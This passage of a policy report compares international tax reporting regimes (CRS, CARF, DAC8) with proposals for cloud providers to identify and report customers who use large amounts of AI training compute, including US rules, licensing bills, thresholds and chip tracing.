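The EU acted early. Its Council approved the directive known as DAC8 in October 2023, requiring member states to apply the rules from 1 January 2026. *How EU and UK crypto platforms are already building your 2027 tax report* (Wright, 2026) notes that platforms in the EU and the United Kingdom may already be recording customers' activity for the first reports.

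Elsewhere, CARF needs a domestic reporting law and normally an agreement under the Multilateral Convention, as the CRS does. According to the OECD, 75 jurisdictions had committed to CARF by December 2025, compared with more than 110 already exchanging under the CRS. Some will start in 2027 and others later. A state can commit before it has a law in place. In *Crypto asset tax transparency* (2026), the Australian Treasury was still seeking comments on draft legislation in October 2026.

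Switzerland plans to start exchanging crypto-asset data in 2028. On 25 November 2026 its government approved a list of 57 partners, including the United Kingdom and every EU member, as Faridi reported in *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* (2026). Only partners that express interest and meet the OECD's standards will receive Swiss data.

In November 2023 the United States and 47 other countries said they intended to work towards exchanging information on crypto-assets by 2027. In early 2025 Noked considered the new Trump administration's position uncertain. The Treasury's draft regulations of November 2025 aim for 2029, so for several years other governments may automatically receive little information about their residents' trades on American platforms.

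### Can evaders avoid the providers?

Noked predicts that CARF will probably fail to shut down what he calls the crypto tax haven. Banks are hard to avoid in traditional finance, but crypto owners can trade directly with one another or use a platform that nobody controls. They can also choose a provider that has no link to a participating state or one that ignores its duty to report. Exempting uncontrolled platforms may also encourage developers to give up control of theirs.

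Evaders could also deceive a provider that follows the rules. Customers can often open accounts remotely, and software does much of the checking, so few employees have a chance to notice anything odd. A customer may make only a few trades before leaving. Noked also warns that some providers check identities less thoroughly than banks do. As with a bank, an evader can trade through a company that claims to be active, which keeps the owner's name out of the report.

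The OECD justifies relying on providers by saying that they play "a central role" in the market and have the best access to the value of trades. It gives no figure for the share of users or trading that passes through them, but the argument plausibly holds for most people. Someone who earns a salary in euros will usually need a provider to buy bitcoin, and will need one again to turn it into money for rent or a house. If Ms Moreau later sells the bitcoin from her cold wallet on a participating platform, France should receive a report of the proceeds.

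The people most likely to evade tax have more reason to look for ways to avoid reporting. Someone who moved bitcoin to a private wallet before 2026 may not appear in the reports until they sell, and they could sell on a platform outside the framework. They may not need to sell if more businesses accept crypto directly. A payment provider must report a merchant's customer only if the purchase exceeds 50,000 dollars and anti-money-laundering law requires the provider to verify the customer's identity. Wider use of stablecoins would make direct payment easier, because people could hold them without being exposed to changes in bitcoin's price.

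Noked's standard is demanding, however. The CRS has not ended offshore evasion either, yet it seems to have reduced it considerably in Denmark. CARF could likewise catch many ordinary investors while missing determined evaders. Noked quotes another legal scholar, Kim, who expected tax reporting to be "especially effective" in digital finance because it had worked in traditional finance. That comparison is weakest for people who can do without a provider. Neither prediction can be tested against exchanged data until 2027.

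### Writing rules for a new industry

Bitcoin launched in January 2009, five years before the CRS, but the CRS mostly did not cover it because its definitions were written for traditional institutions and assets. The first exchanges of information under the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) will take place 18 years after bitcoin's launch. To avoid another delay like this, the OECD defined providers by the service they perform, not the technology they use, and extended the definition of crypto-assets beyond distributed ledgers to "similar technology".

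Firms cannot easily escape a definition based on what they do by redesigning their product, but such a definition does not give the tax authority a list of firms. Many crypto businesses are new and lightly regulated, and some may not know they have to report. Most of the EU states that the European Court of Auditors visited lacked such a list even for the CRS. The OECD suggests that states could make crypto providers register, require a return even from those with nothing to report, or set up an anonymous tip line. They could also ask taxpayers to name the platforms they use. If Ms Moreau named a British platform in her French tax return, France could check whether the United Kingdom knew about it.

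The four links to a state all depend on where the provider is, so they do not cover a platform with no presence in any participating state. DAC8 also requires platforms outside the EU to report their EU customers, but a platform with no staff or assets in Europe may ignore the rule. To enforce the rule, the EU would need leverage over foreign platforms comparable to FATCA's withholding tax, such as control of their access to European banks.

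Where there is no provider, the framework can only record assets leaving for private wallets. The OECD's 2022 draft would have put the wallet addresses in the reports, but the final version dropped them after the industry objected, and the Tax Justice Network criticised the change. Including the addresses would have saved inspectors many requests, but it would also have let anyone who stole the reports link people's names to their wallets and look up what they owned. Keeping the addresses with the provider until an authority requests them seems a reasonable compromise, as long as authorities actually make those requests.

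Noked would go further and presume that the insiders of a supposedly decentralised platform control it unless they prove otherwise. This would take fairly little effort, since the insiders know better than any tax authority who can change the program. He also proposes requiring people who pay with crypto to use wallets that comply with CARF. That would reach many people who avoid trading platforms, but it could also make honest customers identify themselves for small purchases that they could make anonymously with cash.

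## Could cloud and data-centre operators report compute as banks report accounts?

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Some researchers, drawing on banking rules, have proposed that firms with large data centres identify the customers who use the most compute and report some of them to governments. No international system of this kind exists, but in 2024 the US government proposed some of these requirements for American cloud companies.

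### Why a state might want the reports

Developers train AI models on large amounts of data, and training the most capable ones takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A government may fear that such a model could help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and may require approval for training runs above a certain size. It could ask developers to report their own runs, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers have growing incentives to hide what they do. A compute provider, the firm that rents out the chips, has its own record of how many the customer used and for how long.

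Suppose State A requires approval for any training run of more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company there could rent chips in State B, which has no such rule, and control them over the internet without moving staff or equipment. State A's inspectors have no right to enter a data centre in State B. Heim and colleagues expect that some governments, especially those that doubt the risks of AI, may keep their rules light to attract investment, as Ireland kept its corporate tax low.

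Sometimes the state that imposes the restrictions is also the host. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese customers could still rent the same chips from American cloud companies. Shenzhen University did so through Amazon's cloud service, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, and this became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a 2026 briefing by the think tank IAPS, cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That would increase its total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent. The figure is an outside estimate because the US government has no systematic reports from the providers.

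### The original proposals

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on American rules against money laundering, which require banks to verify who their customers are, find out who owns them and report suspicious activity. Compute providers would do the same for any customer whose use passed a threshold, initially the amount of compute used to train leading models such as GPT-4. By one estimate, GPT-4 cost 50 million dollars to train, so the scheme would have affected very few customers in 2023.

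The provider would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Warning signs might include owners in a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. This reporting would be much narrower than reporting under the CRS, which does not depend on suspicion.

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for providers: protecting the models on their machines from theft, keeping records of who used how much compute, verifying what customers said about their use, and enforcing the rules by cutting off access. If the company from State A said it was training several small models, the provider could check whether its pattern of use matched. The provider could also refuse to supply the chips until the company showed it had notified the government.

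Both proposals also consider developers that own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would not let a technology company escape the rules by calling its use internal, and they want extra outside scrutiny wherever provider and developer are the same firm or close partners. (The next section discusses how far this weakens the comparison with banks.)

There are far fewer large compute providers than banks, which should make supervision cheaper. But Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

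### The CRS applied to compute

The table shows what a system closer to the CRS might look like. Entries marked "analogy" apply a CRS rule to compute and do not come from either proposal.

| In the CRS | For compute | Origin of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting financial institution | Firm that operates large AI data centres, even if it uses the chips itself | Heim and colleagues |
| Account | A customer's contract for chips and the chip-hours billed under it | Analogy, though Egan and Heim also measure use from billed chip-hours |
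| Account holder | The company renting the chips, with its registered office and tax number | Egan and Heim |
| Controlling person | Anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25 per cent | Egan and Heim |
| Threshold | A total number of operations, which the government revises regularly | Egan and Heim |
| Report | Once a year, for every customer above the threshold: identity, owners, type of chip, chip-hours and estimated operations | Analogy |
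| Receiving authority | An AI authority in the customer's home state, which gets the report from its counterpart in the host state | Home state from Heim and colleagues, route by analogy |

The threshold matters more here than in the CRS, which covers even individuals' small accounts. A compute threshold would exclude nearly all of a cloud company's customers. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or well above it, because training a leading model takes so much more compute than ordinary work. They suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, so that the provider can complete its checks in time. They also want the threshold revised regularly, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less compute.

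The ownership test is slightly stricter than the usual one in the CRS, so Ms Moreau and her three siblings, with exactly 25 per cent each, would all count as owners.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and examined several companies' privacy policies to find out what information they collect:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
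|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | Partly, with the same drawback |
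| Code, training data and settings of the model | Normally no | The provider does not see it |

A cloud provider knows how much compute a customer uses better than it knows who the customer is. A company could give a false address or rent through a shell company, but it could hardly rent 10,000 chips and be billed for 1,000.

The technical data can also indicate the broad type of work. In 2024, a large training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy data traffic between them and little to the outside world. Running a finished model for the public produces a different pattern. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished AI workloads of ten model types with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers had run most of the workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of equipment, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

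Even an error rate of 5 per cent could cause many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large workloads a year, of which 20 are training runs that it should report. Software that misclassified 5 per cent of each group would flag 19 of the training runs, along with 49 workloads that the provider need not report. The provider would have to ask the customers or investigate further before it reported anyone.

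The provider cannot tell which data trained the model, what the model can do or whether the developer tested it for safety. To find out, it would need access to the customer's code and data, which cloud contracts generally rule out. Confidential computing, which relies on special hardware, might eventually let a customer prove one fact, for example that it had not used a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

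### A 90-day training run

Suppose the company from State A rents 10,000 chips in State B for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the company uses 40 per cent of that capacity on average. The total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The provider can calculate an upper limit of about 7.8 × 10^25 operations from the 21.6 million chip-hours on the bill and the chips' rated speed. To arrive at 3.1 × 10^25, it must also measure how busy the chips were or assume a typical figure.

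An international standard would have to fix the assumptions used to convert bills into operations, such as the speed of each chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent of capacity. That implies that each chip can perform about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second at full capacity. If the speed were 10^15 instead, about 38,000 chips could do the same run in the same time. For identical bills, a provider that assumed the higher speed would report a total almost 60 per cent larger than one that assumed the lower speed.

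Even an accurate total would not show whether the company had broken State A's limit of 10^25 operations for a single run, because developers also use rented chips for experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim note that total use could be two to four times the compute of the final training run. In this example, the final run could have taken between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so it might have been legal. Like a large balance in a CRS report, the total would give State A a reason to ask questions but would not prove a violation.

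The company could also train for about three weeks at each of four providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would record less than 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total used, since 10,000 chips working together are conspicuous even for three weeks.

Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch customers who split their work among them, but warn that US competition law may restrict this. Reports to a common authority would avoid the problem because State A could add up the four totals itself. It would need reports on amounts well below its limit, and the owners' names in case the company had used a different subsidiary each time.

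### Agreements between states

Heim and colleagues come closest to the CRS when they discuss privacy. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, and American demands for reports on European customers could meet similar challenges. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States could instead agree with its allies that providers report to the government of the country where the customer is based. An American cloud company would then report a German developer directly to Germany, whereas banks under the CRS report through their own governments. The American and German governments would exchange some of the information.

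This would work among allies, but a haven that profits from secrecy has little reason to join. Both proposals therefore consider using chip exports as leverage. Under a "club approach", the United States and its partners, which control the manufacture of the most advanced AI chips, could refuse to sell them to states without adequate oversight. Like FATCA's 30 per cent tax, the threat would penalise staying out. Refusing sales could also hurt American chip makers, and the threat would lose its force if other countries learned to make comparable chips. Heim and colleagues also propose an international body like the FATF to align the rules. They describe all this as a subject for further research.

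The American proposals of 2026 are narrower and aim mainly to stop Chinese customers from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. They rely more on permission from the US government than on countries exchanging information.

### The US proposal of January 2024

The closest legal attempt at such reporting is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. It was based on two presidential orders, one that Donald Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services anonymously and one that Joe Biden signed in October 2023 on the safety of AI. An American cloud provider would have had to:

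1. collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses
2. verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigner who had substantial control of a customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it
3. make its foreign resellers carry out the same checks
4. report to the department when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreigner to train a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks.

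A provider could not avoid the last duty by deliberately ignoring what its customers were doing, because "knowledge" included being aware that something was highly probable. The department would set the technical conditions that made a model reportable and update them as the technology changed. It could also restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a country where many people used American cloud services for attacks.

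The rule covered only foreigners, so it did not apply to a model that an American company trained in the United States. It also did not count the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers, so a customer might have avoided the rule by renting from one, unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's services. The CRS has less of a gap here because it covers banks according to where they operate.

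During an earlier consultation, some companies and other commenters had warned that hackers would get round the identity checks and that foreign customwould move to non-American providers. When the comment period on the new proposal closed in April 2024, Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected the final rules by the end of the year, but they did not appear. In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order that was the basis for the reports on training runs. The AGORA database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy of the text from March 2025, still lists the rule as proposed. According to Issues in Science and Technology, American cloud providers still had no binding duty in spring 2026 to verify their customers or share information about them with the government.

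The 2023 order had also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example. These reports would have given the government a list of the largest operators.

### Licences for remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would rely on licences rather than reports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security does not regard providing cloud services as an export, so a Chinese company that may not buy a chip can rent time on it. The act would let the bureau require a licence for such access and punish violations. The bureau would first have to find that the use could pose "a serious risk"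 to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

The Senate version, which two senators introduced in December 2025, is narrower. According to IAPS, it covers only customers connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only if they rent the machines directly. These customers could still train a model outside the bill's scope by using a managed service, where the cloud company operates the machines for them. IAPS wants the Senate to include these services. The House version is so broad that it may cover the use of finished AI models over the internet.

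The act was still a bill in late June 2026, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. There is no sign that the Senate had passed it by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Under a reporting rule, the customer can go ahead and the provider tells the government who is using the compute. The customer would have to wait for permission under a licensing rule, and the government may refuse it. For State A, a yearly report would help to detect a prohibited training run but would usually arrive after the run had finished. A licence could stop the run before it began, but only if the state with authority over the provider required one. State A could not impose a licence on State B's data centres, but it might persuade State B to send reports.

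Licensing also depends on some of the same checks. A provider cannot refuse an unlicensed Chinese company if it does not know the company is Chinese, so Issues in Science and Technology argues that the act would need strong identity rules to work. In June 2026, two House members introduced a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could stay silent to keep a large customer.

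## Where does the comparison between banks and cloud operators fail?

Ms Moreau's bank is a separate business from her, whereas many AI developers belong to the company that owns their chips. France can also tax her interest without knowing what she plans to do with the money, but a government worried about AI needs to know what those chips are computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) calls customer checks for compute "a natural extension" of their success in finance. A law could oblige cloud companies to report their largest customers, so that none could stay silent to keep a contract, but both differences would remain.

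### Developers that supply themselves

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company, Google |
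| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly SpaceX's own data centres |

The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be between 1 and 2.5 million. By the central estimates, the three developers inside larger companies used about half of the total. If Google reported on DeepMind, it would be reporting on itself, much like Ms Moreau's managed company in the British Virgin Islands.

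Developers that rent may also move away from cloud companies. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will rent new American data centres that two investors, Macquarie and GIC, will own. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks about leasing up to 1 gigawatt directly from a property developer, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers. A landlord that supplied only the building and the electricity would not know the chip-hours, just as a bank that rents out a safe-deposit box does not know what is inside.

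The best reply is an outside audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each developer log all its computing work and publish a summary, for example every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. They want the summaries included in the company's financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its compute and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

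Auditors would have few companies to cover. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the audits would have to be very accurate. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat, and argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a developer with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips. At the speed assumed for the training run in State B, these could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, or 19 times State A's limit. An error of that size may be acceptable for verifying a general slowdown in AI research, which is what Dean and Larsen have in mind, but not for ruling out a single prohibited run.

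### What the computation is for

A tax authority can multiply 40,000 euros of interest by a tax rate. There is no comparable formula for 3 × 10^25 operations, because one customer might use them to train a model that can break into computer networks and another to answer millions of harmless questions. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and the rest to run finished models. A provider can often tell which of these a customer is doing, but it cannot tell whether a training run is dangerous.

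Researchers use the amount of compute as a stand-in for danger because they lack a better measure. Scher and Thiergart (2025) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that rules might ideally restrict dangerous development directly, but that researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to do this.

The CRS reporting calendar makes matters worse. If the 90-day run ended on 31 March 2026, the provider would report it in the spring of 2027, and State A might receive the report that September, 18 months after the run. France can still collect tax on interest that it learns about late, but State A cannot recall a model once the developer has released it or someone has copied it.

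The delay is fairly easy to fix, since providers measure use continuously for billing and could report every month. They could also act on what they see. Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a manufacturer has no control over a chip after selling it.

Purpose is harder to establish, because only the developer knows it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests making the developer account for the provider's entire total. Suppose the company in State B has a bill for 21.6 million chip-hours and can document permitted uses for 20 million. At full rated speed, the remaining 1.6 million chip-hours could supply at most 5.8 × 10^24 operations, too few for a run above State A's limit of 10^25. State A would have learned this without seeing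 the model, but it would still need to check that the documented uses were real, for instance by having inspectors rerun a sample.

Dean and Larsen's audits would go further and separate research that makes models more capable from other work. They admit they cannot define the boundary precisely, and a developer would have good reason to classify doubtful projects as permitted.

### Use split among providers

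Under the CRS, a saver gains little by dividing money among several banks, because banks report even small personal accounts and the home state can add up the balances. If cloud operators report only customers above a compute threshold, a customer can avoid being reported by dividing work among several providers and staying below the threshold at each.

Using several providers is also normal, so it doesn't raise suspicion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI among Anthropic's suppliers. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for additional sites of just 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects were running late, according to Uko's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (2026).

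Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare their lists of customers near the threshold using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists have in common. They also suggest that American providers report to the government every six months how much compute they sold to each region, so that a sudden rise in small contracts would be noticeable. Comparing lists fails if a customer uses a different company name with each provider, and neither measure covers providers in states that do not take part.

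Reporting smaller contracts to a common authority would be a more robust solution. It would produce more reports, but still far fewer than tax authorities exchange under the CRS.

### Trade secrets and personal data

A bank's report shows a government how much money someone has, but a developer's records can contain its code, training data and customers' conversations. Even the amount of compute it uses can be sensitive, and developers usually keep that secret from competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that disclosing some of the company's figures had a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

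However, the provider already knows how much compute a customer uses, and Heim and Egan argue that using billing data therefore sacrifices no privacy. The provider may even be a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre from xAI, which also develops leading models. If Anthropic can accept a rival knowing roughly how much compute it uses there, a confidential yearly report to a government seems tolerable. Baker and colleagues also expect that inspectors could account for compute less intrusively than for other resources.

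The objection is stronger if a government also wants to know the purpose. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would identify users. They would also include transcripts of what users wrote, unless the customer had chosen a service that keeps no data. An auditor could read such logs at the developer's premises, but sending them abroad in bulk would raise more serious privacy questions than the CRS does. The receiving state may also have AI companies or armed forces that want to copy a foreign model, whereas a tax authority has no comparable use for Ms Moreau's balance. A system like the CRS would limit this risk by sending each developer's figures only to the developer's home state, which could usually demand them anyway.

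### Thresholds that go out of date

The US order of 2023 initially set its threshold for reporting training runs at 10^26 operations. Heim and Egan supported the figure that December because it excluded existing models but would cover the next generation. Three years later, the threshold misses many of the models it was meant to cover. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art.

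According to IT之家, McCandlish attributes much of the recent AI progress to better algorithms. If these cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need only 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026. Increasingly capable models could therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold, whereas inflation gradually lifts more accounts above the fixed thresholds in the CRS.

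On the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for most of the proposed agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 may have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that with newer techniques a model of the same strength would need about 10^26. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would barely cover such a model, and the next improvement would put it below the threshold.

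Governments could respond by lowering the threshold regularly. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations for large developers, even though it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. But a lower threshold also covers more harmless work, and governments would have to agree on each change. That may be difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for international agreements that would prohibit training above a set limit, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

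A measure of what a model can do would become outdated more slowly. Kaplan discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text in the first stage of its training. It does not reflect the later stage, in which developers teach the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Cloud companies could not report it either, because they do not see the model.

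### What would a state gain?

When France learns about Ms Moreau's interest, it can collect up to 18,000 euros a year. A report on a training run brings in no money, unless the state fines the developer or charges for permits. State A would mainly gain the ability to enforce its own AI rules on companies that compute abroad. If enforcement prevented a dangerous model, every other country would benefit, including those that had sent no reports. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the reporting to others.

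Reciprocity could still work between countries that have both developers and data centres. Britain and France, for example, could each learn what their own companies were doing in the other country. A state with cheap electricity, large data centres and no developers would receive almost no information in return, and might lose customers who wanted privacy.

Such a state may have more to lose than a banking haven. Chips are expensive and lose value quickly, so an operator wants to keep them in use. A single tenant can also provide a lot of revenue. Anthropic's contract for Colossus 1 and part of a second xAI site costs up to 15 billion dollars a year. Heim and Egan warn that if the United States acted alone, customers could move to less regulated places and cloud companies could shift their business to foreign entities.

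Banking havens without an income tax also gained little from reciprocity. They joined the CRS under political pressure, knowing that their rivals had to join as well. A compute agreement could give hosts the same assurance. Fewer hosts would have to join, since few places have the electricity and chips for very large training runs, but someone would still have to pressure them.

### Chips in place of a withholding tax

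FATCA worked because foreign banks needed American investments. Data centres need advanced chips, and the United States claims authority over many of them, including ones that foreign companies make abroad using American technology. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how the US government has begun to attach conditions to these chips.

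In early 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule that rationed chips worldwide and gave close allies more than others. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but has used some of the same ideas in individual deals. The administration said that licences for certain Middle Eastern countries would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". When it began to consider some chip sales to China case by case, it required exporters to make the final recipients screen their own customers to prevent prohibited users from gaining remote access.

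The Commerce Department also published warning signs for exporters. One is a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China. Another is a data centre that cannot show that it has enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered. The department wants extra scrutiny of sites of 10 megawatts or more. Exporters may not rely on a signed statement if other facts contradict it, which resembles the CRS rule on self-certifications. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to pay $140 million over sales that it had reason to know were illegal.

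These conditions already make foreign data centres check their customers in return for access to an American product. But they are narrower than FATCA. They mainly target Chinese and military users, so an American developer training a dangerous model in the Gulf might pass every check. Any reports the deals require would go to Washington, not to the customer's home state as under the CRS.

The timing of the pressure also differs. FATCA's tax applies to every payment, but a data centre can keep using the chips it already has. The United States prohibits companies from using or servicing chips they know were exported illegally, but this is hard to enforce abroad. Withholding the next generation of chips is a stronger threat. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If that pace continued, a data centre that received no new chips would lose two thirds of its share of the total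 within a year.

A bank had no substitute for the American financial market, but a data centre may be able to buy chips from China. Slower chips can do the same work if it uses more of them. At the speed assumed earlier, about 3,200 chips can perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the chips are a third as fast, the same run needs about 9,600. Better algorithms weaken the pressure further, because a developer that needs less compute can more easily manage with inferior chips.

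The United States has tried to block this alternative. In May 2025 it warned that certain advanced Chinese chips had probably needed an American licence during their design and production, and that anyone who used them without authorisation could face prison. That may deter companies with business in America, but it matters little to others. The United States could also lose the hosts altogether if it asks too much of them. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese customers would encourage China to develop its own.

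The pressure is considerable for now, because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips and Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect production to spread much in the coming years. In the longer run, it would need China's cooperation. The present American conditions give China little reason to cooperate, because they are mainly meant to keep Chinese users out.

### Why chips are easier to trace than money

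Ms Moreau can move a million euros to another country in minutes and hold bitcoin without an intermediary. Advanced AI chips, however, depend on a few companies. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips require. A government with access to these companies' records could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

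Sales records could also partly solve the problem of developers that supply their own computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose that national authorities compare the complete records of chip makers and distributors with the data centres that owners have declared. International inspectors would check samples. If Google bought a million chips but declared 900,000, the seller's records would show the difference, much as an employer's report shows a wage that a worker hasn't declared.

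According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. It has located only 15 per cent in specific data centres, but it was looking only for the largest sites.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellite images can show its cooling equipment and often its power lines. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed the four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But small data centres look much like other commercial buildings, and a determined state might be able to hide a larger one.

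This makes lower thresholds harder to enforce. Under the assumptions above, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips and 32 megawatts, and satellites should be able to find a site that large. A run of 10^25, the threshold that Anthropic now recommends, needs only about 3 megawatts. Inspectors could not rely on satellites to find a site that small and would depend more on sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers.

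Tracking chips from the factory works for sites of any size, but it misses chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing chips may have no identifiable owner. The parties to an agreement would have to find these chips before their list of data centres could be complete, and the list would still show only where the chips were, not what they were computing.
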